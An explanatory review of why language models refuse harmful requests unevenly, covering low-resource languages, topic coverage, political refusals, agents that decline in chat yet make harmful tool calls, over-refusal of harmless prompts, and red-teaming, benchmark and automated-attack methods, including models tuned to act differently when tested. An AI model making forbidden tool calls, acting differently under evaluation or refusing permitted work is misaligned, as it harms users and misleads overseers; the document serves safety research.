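A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and still answered. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) attributes weaker refusals outside English to poor recognition. It finds that activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more in other languages than in English. Aziz and colleagues, who extended the set of translated prompts introduced in that paper, argue that this explanation is incomplete, because the models they studied often represented the harm and still did not refuse.

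To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction from prompts in the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They then measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The rate was above 85% in most languages, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

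The harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refused. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction in Qwen's activations, the model refused more of these prompts, but low-resource languages required a larger increase.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker connection to English. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones and measured how much of the English difference remained:

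retained share = 100% × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

If the English difference is (3, 4) and the Swahili difference is (0.5, 0.125), the retained share is 2/25, or 8%. In most combinations of model and language, the actual share was below 10%. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A model can retain only a small share of the English score difference in another language and still recognize harmful prompts well. In the example, harmful prompts score 5 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 0.4 points higher in Swahili. If the scores within each Swahili group have a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one 92% of the time. But a model that refuses only above a threshold set for English would answer nearly all the harmful Swahili prompts. Aziz and colleagues measured the order of the scores, and Oppong and colleagues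 measured the size of the difference, so both could be right about the same model.

That can't reconcile all their results. For literal translations, Oppong and colleagues found negative retained shares for Amharic in both Llama (−7.4%) and Qwen 2.5 (−1.2%), which means that harmful prompts scored slightly lower than safe ones. Aziz and colleagues found harmful Amharic prompts scoring higher in models from the same families. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

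| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages compared with high-resource ones | 13, of which 6 low-resource | 4, all African |
| Source of the direction | ten languages combined | English only |
| Layer used | the one where the direction most affects refusal | layer 16 for the main results |
| Harmful prompts | machine translations of standard test sets | translations corrected by native speakers, and localised versions |
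| Main measure | how well scores separate harmful from harmless prompts | how much of the English difference remains |
| Changed the activations? | yes | no |

Aziz and colleagues may have overestimated how well the models recognize harmful prompts, because many of their harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as harm. They also tested their classifiers on two other safety benchmarks, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Gemma's best classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. For Llama, a classifier trained only on high-resource languages was 65% accurate on one and 56% on the other. The evidence for recognition is therefore strong for Gemma and much weaker for Llama.

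Aziz and colleagues read the activation at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A low score there may therefore partly measure the failure to refuse instead of explaining it.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated that a model would start its answer with a standard refusal phrase about 1% of the time on average. This probably greatly underestimates the refusal rate, since it misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. They also point out that Amharic script breaks into many small tokens, which could distort the activations before any safety-related processing. However, some answers showed clear understanding. For example, a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

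The explanation may differ by model. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that strengthened the harmfulness direction for prompts it labelled harmful and removed it for those it labelled harmless. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The classifier had mislabelled as harmless 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. Of those that Qwen still answered, it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, so Qwen answered them even with the direction strengthened.

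Models may be worst at recognizing harmful requests in the languages with the least training text. Ivanova measured how distinctly harmful and harmless prompts clustered in Qwen's activations, on a scale where 1 means clearly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Yoruba 0.09, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. The model refused most in the languages with the clearest clusters. This is only one model, and overlapping clusters can still differ along a single direction, but the result suggests that the internal signal of harm is weaker in some languages.

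### Does refusal training carry over between languages?

Training in one language can improve refusals in many others. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from two Llama models whose refusals other developers had largely removed, then trained them with DPO on different mixes of languages. The table shows average attack success rates. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

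| Training data | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

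Training on English examples alone removed most of the failures in every language, but adding other languages helped the 70B model considerably. After English-only training, attacks on it still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve languages. The multilingual mix also had twelve times as many examples, so some of this gain may come from the extra data rather than the variety of languages.

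The 8B model's results seem to contradict this, since English-only training worked better for the smaller languages than training in all twelve. But English-only training also made the model much less likely to answer in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% for Slovenian, Slovak, Czech and German. It may have learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language.

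Transfer was also uneven between languages. Attacks on an 8B model trained only in English succeeded 6.2% of the time in Latvian. Attacks on one trained only in Latvian succeeded 35.0% of the time in English and 8.1% of the time in Latvian. Both models were trained on the same number of examples, so the difference must come from something else, such as how well the model already knew each language or the quality of the examples.

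The model began refusing in German even though its new training data contained no German refusals. This is evidence against a version of the density hypothesis in which similarity depends on the words of a prompt, but it fits a version in which the model represents a request similarly in both languages. However, Meta had already trained the original models to refuse, and removing refusals does not necessarily erase what they had learned, so the English examples may have restored old refusals in German instead of creating new ones.

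*The Language Barrier* (2024) concludes that training on translated preference data is not enough for low-resource languages, because the models saw too little of them in pretraining. The later *How I Aligned Your Model* reports better results with a much larger multilingual dataset. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in 44 languages cut Olmo 3 7B's attack success rate on the multilingual HarmBench requests from 21.5% to 2.9%. Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. The training and test prompts came from different sources but went through the same template process, which may have made this transfer look easier than it would be with requests from real users.

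The training also raised Olmo's refusals of the matching harmless prompts from 2.7% to 19.8%, but for the Swiss model Apertus 8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.3% to 6.3% and attack success fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. Some of the remaining refusals may be reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample of the prompts and agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones.

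## Which topics and kinds of task are thinly covered?

Coverage tends to be thin for topics that dataset builders left off their lists, and for requests that ask the model to carry out a task rather than write about it. But a low refusal rate can have other causes, such as a company policy that permits the content.

### How a list of harms becomes a gap

Harm taxonomies, the lists of topics that dataset builders work from, vary in scope and detail. One might have a single heading for illegal activities, while another separates tax fraud from illegal drug use. A broad heading can have many examples even if some of the crimes under it have none.

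*SORRY-Bench* sorted the prompts from ten earlier safety datasets into 44 narrow topics and found them spread very unevenly. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as fraud, and crimes against animals were also scarce. Only a few of the datasets covered legal advice or political campaigning.

The researchers got the 44 topics by merging the older lists and having GPT-4 assign each prompt to a topic. Four people then read the prompts that didn't fit any topic, and added or split topics until they agreed the list was complete. This method catches any harm that at least one of the ten earlier datasets touched on, but a harm missing from all of them would not show up among the leftover prompts, so the new list could have the same gap.

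### Refusal rates by topic

*SORRY-Bench* tested 56 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with ten requests on each of 44 topics. On average, the models helped with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models readily gave legal advice. For 41 of the topics, at least one model refused all ten requests, so developers can evidently train refusals on almost any topic. Results for a single model and topic are rough, because a model that refused all ten requests could still help with up to 26% of requests on that topic.

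The number of prompts on a topic in the public datasets predicts these rates poorly. The researchers do not name any of the three most-refused topics as overrepresented. Self-harm prompts are scarce, yet Larsen's models responded to them far more consistently than to copyright requests. This is only weak evidence against the density hypothesis, because the ten datasets were built mainly for testing and companies may train on a very different mix.

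Refusal rates can also change quickly between versions. Llama 2 70B helped with 12% of the *SORRY-Bench* requests and Llama 3 70B with 35%, while the share that Google's Gemini models helped with fell from 33% to 7% within about a year. The 2024 figures therefore don't show which topics today's models refuse.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers the newest models on two of the most dangerous topics, chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. Developers guard these topics especially closely, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same models handle topics that get less attention.

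### Too few examples, or a different policy?

A low refusal rate is a coverage gap only if the developer wanted the model to refuse. For example, earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on sex, but GPT-4o answered most of them. It still refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. The change was probably deliberate, because OpenAI had published a policy in May 2024 that allowed advice on sex and ruled out explicit writing. A shortage of training examples is also unlikely to explain such different treatment of two closely related topics.

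People disagree about whether answering requests for legal advice does any harm. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten of these requests, while most other models answered them. Countries also disagree about hate speech, some of which is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. A benchmark that scores every answer on such topics as a failure partly measures whether the developer agrees with the benchmark's definition of harm.

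When a model answers a harmful request, a shortage of training examples is the most likely cause if the developer's policy forbids the content, most people agree that it is harmful, and the model recognises the harm or refuses the same request in another form. A developer can check this by adding refusals on that topic to the training data and comparing the model's behaviour on that topic with its behaviour on others.

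### Criticising governments

Models can refuse some political topics more often than others even where no company has announced a rule. The Oversight Board studied this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms and is funded through a trust that Meta set up. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies and collected 13,524 answers.

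Two of the prompts asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. (The Board also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.) The average hides large differences between models:

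| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other prompts showed no such divide. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, with little difference between the groups. A deliberate rule would apply to every country alike, so it would produce roughly this pattern.

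The flyers look more like the work of a learned tendency. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals cited a rule against flyers about any political leader, whatever the country. Yet it wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, three of five about Japan's prime minister, and none about Xi Jinping. Its refusal rate for flyers and limericks about Taiwan was 47.5%, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, so a rule about obeying local law would not explain this. The model may simply associate Taiwan with a sensitive dispute. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have swapped the labels of several other models, since those rows contradict its text, but the Claude figures are consistent.)

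Training a model to keep people safe could have a similar effect. The models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, and a flyer could get a protester arrested. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. But, as the Board notes, a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

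Governments can also influence models indirectly, through the text they publish or censor. The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), describes a separate study in *Nature* of this influence. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is generally not considered one, but answered the same question in Chinese by saying that it depends on the definition. The researchers concluded that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

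The Oversight Board's study found a fairly strong association between restrictive places and refusals. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 27. The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian address and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so blocking aimed at users in the restrictive countries can't be the cause. But it chose only ten places, and those with harsh speech laws are also more dangerous for protesters and differ in what has been written about their leaders. The Board could not separate these causes and did not rule out deliberate restrictions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always brought up laws against insulting the monarch when asked about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but only the developers could say whether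 anyone trained it to do that.

### The same request in chat and as a task

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database or an email account. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that software carries out. A model that declines to explain how to alter a student's grade might still alter the grade if it has a tool to do so.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. Each request stayed the same, and only the instructions and tools around it changed. The table gives the refusal rates of eight open models.

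| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
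| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Giving it the tools lowered the refusal rate by 16 percentage points on average, even though it was told to answer in words. Telling it to use them increased the average drop to 39 points.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, and gave them to five open models. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R7B) and 52% (Qwen 3 14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Command R7B's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

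The effect of tools is probably somewhat smaller than this gap. The tool versions were also worded differently, and each request got only one chat answer, so some of the mismatches may be random. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Leading commercial models have the problem too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 17,420 simulated tasks, most of them harmful. All six sometimes refused in words but made a forbidden tool call during the same task. This happened 219 times even with safety reminders, in at most about 5% of the harmful tasks with those reminders. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so a model that fetched patient records and then declined to reveal them counts as one of these cases. That is less serious than handing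 the records over, but the model still opened files it shouldn't have.

The gap may be shrinking. Rodríguez and colleagues found the four smallest drops, from 16 to 27 points, in the four newest models (both Gemma 4 models, Ministral 3 and GPT-OSS). The older Llama and Qwen models dropped by 28 to 84 points. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison is between different companies' models and Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well as the weakest of the newer ones.

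Results from robots are less encouraging. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robotics model controlled real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials across five hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly across models and tasks, that model refused that task every time. The test did not put the same requests to the models in chat, so it can't show how much the robot arms contributed to the low refusal rate.

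### Why a model may refuse to describe an act but still do it

Safety data consists mostly of single chat messages paired with written answers. It teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal, but a tool call begins with different tokens. Developers also train models to use tools when asked, which can conflict with refusing. Wei and colleagues' two explanations, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, therefore both predict weaker refusals in agents. Alignment training on chat may fail to generalise to agent tasks for the same reasons.

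Rodríguez and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in the models' activations when tools were present, but that a request needed a higher harmfulness score before the model refused it. This suggests that the problem is not mainly a failure to recognise harm. Suppose a model refuses chat requests that score above 4 and tool requests that score above 6. If a request for fake reviews scored 5.4, the model would refuse to write them in chat but would post them if it had the tools.

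Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal signal was also weaker in four of their five models when the models had tools. When they restored it to its chat level, 90% of Gemma 3's unsafe calls disappeared, but only 13% to 34% of the other models' did, so a weaker signal is only part of the explanation. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call at all instead of a safer one.

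In longer tasks, the harm may also be spread over many steps. An agent told to improve a restaurant's ratings might read existing reviews, draft ten short texts about the food and open several accounts. Each step could be innocent, and the deception becomes obvious only when the agent posts the texts as if they came from customers. A model that judges each step separately may never see a request that resembles the refusal examples it was trained on. This can't explain the results of Gupta and colleagues, though, because they scored a model's immediate response to a single request.

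Long conversations could spread harm across messages in the same way. Requests in images or speech should also get weaker refusals if the safety data is mostly text and the model represents the same request differently in each medium. Both predictions follow from the density hypothesis. Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological weapons can't test the prediction about long conversations, because they combine single messages with longer exchanges.

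## How are the gaps found?

Developers can't fix a coverage gap until someone finds it, and nobody can test every possible request. Fixed benchmarks are the least useful for finding unknown gaps, because they contain only the requests their makers wrote down. Paired prompts, human testers and automated search are better at this, and records of real use can contain requests that no tester imagined.

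### Fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same list of prompts. If the list is sorted by topic, the results can show which topics models handle poorly, but they can't show gaps on topics the list leaves out. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. The Stanford project runs the same five benchmarks on every model.

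Some of those five test sets have since become too easy to tell most models apart. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM's results for 81 models. On three of the four sets that test refusals of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. These sets could still catch a new model that is much worse than its predecessors.

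The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, but its score mixes different behaviours. The analysis used 398 of the 400 prompts in HELM's version: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Models' abilities on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with their abilities on contextual requests, but at only 0.45 with their abilities on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that fails only the 100 copyright prompts scores 75%, the same as a model that instead fails 100 of the other prompts, which include requests about cybercrime and chemical weapons.

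*BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 analysis by the Allen Institute for AI, found similar mixtures in other benchmarks. It used the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks to look for the abilities that best explained them, without any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two, which the institute calls safety and general reasoning. Results on harmful WildJailbreak prompts mostly reflected safety, while results on the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning. Two benchmarks in the institute's own safety suite for Olmo 3, on social bias and dangerous knowledge, also reflected reasoning more than safety. Differences between the Olmo 3 models' average safety scores may therefore come partly from reasoning ability rather than refusals.

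The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of test results, notes that the original evaluation wraps its requests in 16 attack methods, while HELM sends the requests directly and uses a different judge.

### Ten prompts in place of hundreds

A full benchmark is expensive, so researchers have looked for shorter versions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, collected the answers of 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. For each benchmark they fitted a simpler version of the formula that Zhang and colleagues used to compare languages:

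probability of passing a prompt = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. A model usually passes by refusing a harmful request, but on the hard subset of OR-Bench it passes by answering a harmless one.

Three factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities, compared with 47% for a single factor. The researchers call them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure strictness, and their results correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench measures the opposite, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that did well on harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

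The contextual-harm factor is less convincing. It is based on a health benchmark and AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests. These were also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a keyword rule, so the factor may partly reflect errors in keyword scoring.

To shorten a benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues pick the prompts that reveal most about a model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

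A prompt that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives about 25 times as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating prompt with a 99% chance. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative prompt for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

About ten such prompts estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or the OR-Bench subset with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. They also ranked models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. With 50 prompts, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

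A test this short is good at ranking models but poor at finding rare gaps. *SORRY-Bench* covers 44 topics, so ten prompts leave at least 34 of them untested. If a model fails every request on one topic, ten random prompts have only a 21% chance of including any of those requests. An adaptive test may do even worse, because it avoids prompts that a model of that general ability would almost certainly refuse, which are the ones where a failure would be unexpected. The researchers also dropped prompts on which every model got the same result. Those prompts can't help rank these models, but a future model might be the first to fail one.

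The same statistics can help find gaps if the tester keeps every answer. A model that passes hard prompts but fails easy ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for models that behave differently when someone is testing them. They told models to be as cautious as possible, but only on the type of harm where each was weakest. The method flagged 90% of these runs, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A natural gap on one topic should produce an odd pattern too, although they did not test this.

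### Paired tests

A paired test asks for the same thing in two versions that differ in one feature, such as tense, language or the stated purpose. Suppose a tester writes 200 harmful requests, each in the present tense and in the past tense, and gets these results:

| | Past tense refused | Past tense answered |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense refused | 150 | 30 |
| Present tense answered | 6 | 14 |

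The model refused 180 of the 200 present-tense versions (90%) and 156 of the past-tense versions (78%). The 12-point difference comes entirely from the 36 pairs in which the model refused only one version. It refused only the present-tense version in 30 pairs and only the past-tense version in 6, which gives (30 − 6) / 200 = 12%. The other 164 pairs contribute equally to both refusal rates.

If tense made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each of the 36 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would happen only about once in 14,000 tests. Pairing also lowers the estimate's margin of error to about 5.6 points, compared with 7.1 if the tester had used a different 200 requests for each tense.

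Comparing outcomes pair by pair can show effects that the average refusal rates hide. If 20 pairs had changed from refusal to compliance and 20 had changed the other way, the two refusal rates would be equal, even though changing the tense would appear to have changed the outcome for 40 requests. Some of those changes could be random, because a model may not answer the same way twice. The tester can check by asking the present-tense versions again and counting how many outcomes change without any rewording.

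One small experiment of this kind, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, asked four Claude and Gemini models to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones. It used the same 100 items with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". For some of the models, adding the phrase increased refusals of this harmless task, which a benchmark with only one version of each prompt could not have shown.

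Testers can also keep most of a request's wording but change whether it is harmful, as Röttger and colleagues did in XSTest. A good model should answer the two versions differently. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with a harmless one. Each adversarial prompt also has its own list of four to seven questions for the judges, which leaves less to their interpretation than a general definition of harm.

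Paired tests miss any feature that nobody thought to vary. They also don't flag requests where a model fails on both versions, such as the 14 in the table that it answered in both tenses. If the judge is worse at recognising refusals of one version, for example because the model declines in another language, the error will look like an effect of the change.

### One score for harmful and harmless requests

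On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores models on both kinds of request. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five evaluations. Four are based on the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used. The index covered 56 models at launch.

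The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Weidener and colleagues instead rank models in *RefusalBench* by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The table applies both measures to the imaginary models from the first section, assuming a simple average in which refusals count for two-thirds.

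| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Weighted average | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0 |
| Cautious | 95% | 70% | 87% | 65 |
| Selective | 90% | 95% | 92% | 85 |

The selective model ranks first under both, but the cautious model would rank first if refusals counted for more than five-sixths of the average. Choosing the weights means judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

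Real models can differ even more. Nine models in *RefusalBench* refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous biology requests, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. J is therefore between 92 and 97 for Grok and at most 9 for Kimi.

Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by a model from refusals by the API, the service through which customers' software reaches the model. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a filter may block a request, and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This imitates what a determined user could do with each model. But the index therefore compares proprietary models plus any filters with open-weight models alone, so a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better refusal training.

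Ubicloud, a cloud company, reports blocked prompts separately instead of counting them in its refusal rates. Excluding the prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked raises Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on HarmBench from 59.7% to 91.3%. The higher figure comes closer to measuring refusal training, but it may be too low, since the classifier probably removes the most obviously harmful prompts.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so a model doesn't score badly just because its developer has a different policy on, say, political content. But Artificial Analysis deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles those topics well.

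### Human testers

Human testers can adapt to a model's replies, so they can find gaps that appear only later in a conversation. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), all four refused the first requests for help with violence and damage to infrastructure. But within 12 hours on each platform, the investigators had information that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

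A benchmark with one message per request would have recorded four refusals. This fits the density hypothesis's prediction about long conversations. But there were only four tests, and persistent testers also have more chances to succeed through random variation, so conversation length may not be the main cause.

Testers have to choose between comparing models fairly and searching one model thoroughly. For one of its evaluations, Scale AI had people write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting a particular model, and the person who selected the final set had not seen any model's answers. This prevents the set from being tailored to one model's weaknesses, but it also means testers can't notice a weakness and pursue it, which is the main advantage of using people.

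Public contests draw on more people and ideas than a company's own staff can provide. Gray Swan has run 19 such contests, collected 8.5 million conversations from people attacking models, and uses attacks from the contests in its benchmarks. But contestants have little reason to explore a topic where no attacks succeed, or to look for new gaps once a known trick works.

Attacks by people can also be collected into a fixed benchmark. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a set of 995 prompts taken from conversations with human testers. This set is one of the three on which the models in HELM now pass nearly every prompt. Lists of old failures quickly become outdated, since even a new pretraining run on the same text changes which prompts a model fails on.

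The effort needed to find a failure is another useful measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail. The price reflects how hard it is to find one dependable way past a model's safeguards, but not how many other ways there are.

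### Automated search

Automated search uses software, often another language model, to propose test prompts and a judge to score the answers. It can try far more prompts than people can. If the search earns credit only for failures, though, it tends to find one weakness and then produce hundreds of slight variations on it. Researchers therefore also reward variety, which they can measure as

variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of successful prompts

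Suppose a search finds three failures and each pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.9. The variety is 0.1. If a second search finds three failures whose pairs have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the variety is 0.7, and the second search has probably revealed more about the model.

Another way to measure variety is to sort requests into a grid and count the cells where the search finds at least one failure. Combining the 44 topics of *SORRY-Bench* with the eight grammatical forms of *Mood Matters* would give 352 cells. An empty cell may mean that the model refuses all such requests or that the search hasn't tried the right one. The grid also leaves out any type of harm that isn't among its topics. And failures in different cells can have the same cause, so filling many cells doesn't prove that the search has found many separate gaps.

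Judge error becomes a bigger problem in a large search because the search keeps whatever the judge flags. If 50 of 100,000 prompts get a harmful answer, a judge that catches all 50 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers will flag about 150 answers, and two-thirds of them will be false alarms. If the search then writes more prompts like the flagged ones, it may end up exploring the judge's weaknesses instead of the model's.

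### Complaints and conversation logs

Everyday users send requests that testers would never write. After an update to Google's Gemini app in late August 2026, users complained that it blocked creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a small critical blog, reports that the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The rating may have fallen for other reasons too, and the complaints are about filters rather than refusals the model learned.

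Complaints from users, such as novelists whose scenes get blocked, are much better at revealing over-refusals than missed harmful requests, because a fraudster who gets useful help has a reason to keep quiet.

Companies can look for those cases in their conversation logs, which outsiders can't see. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request and the model answers 5% of those requests, a reviewer reading at random would have to read 200,000 conversations on average to find one failure. A classifier can pick out suspicious conversations first, but one trained on the same categories as the model may miss exactly the requests that the model fails to refuse. Logs also contain only what people have already asked, so reviewers can't use them to find gaps that nobody has used yet.

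### Leaks, shared blind spots and the missing denominator

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in training data. A model trained on them may refuse those prompts without refusing others like them, so its score will overstate how well it refuses. A tester can check for this by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If the model refuses 99% of the public prompts but only 85% of the new ones, training on the public prompts is a likely explanation.

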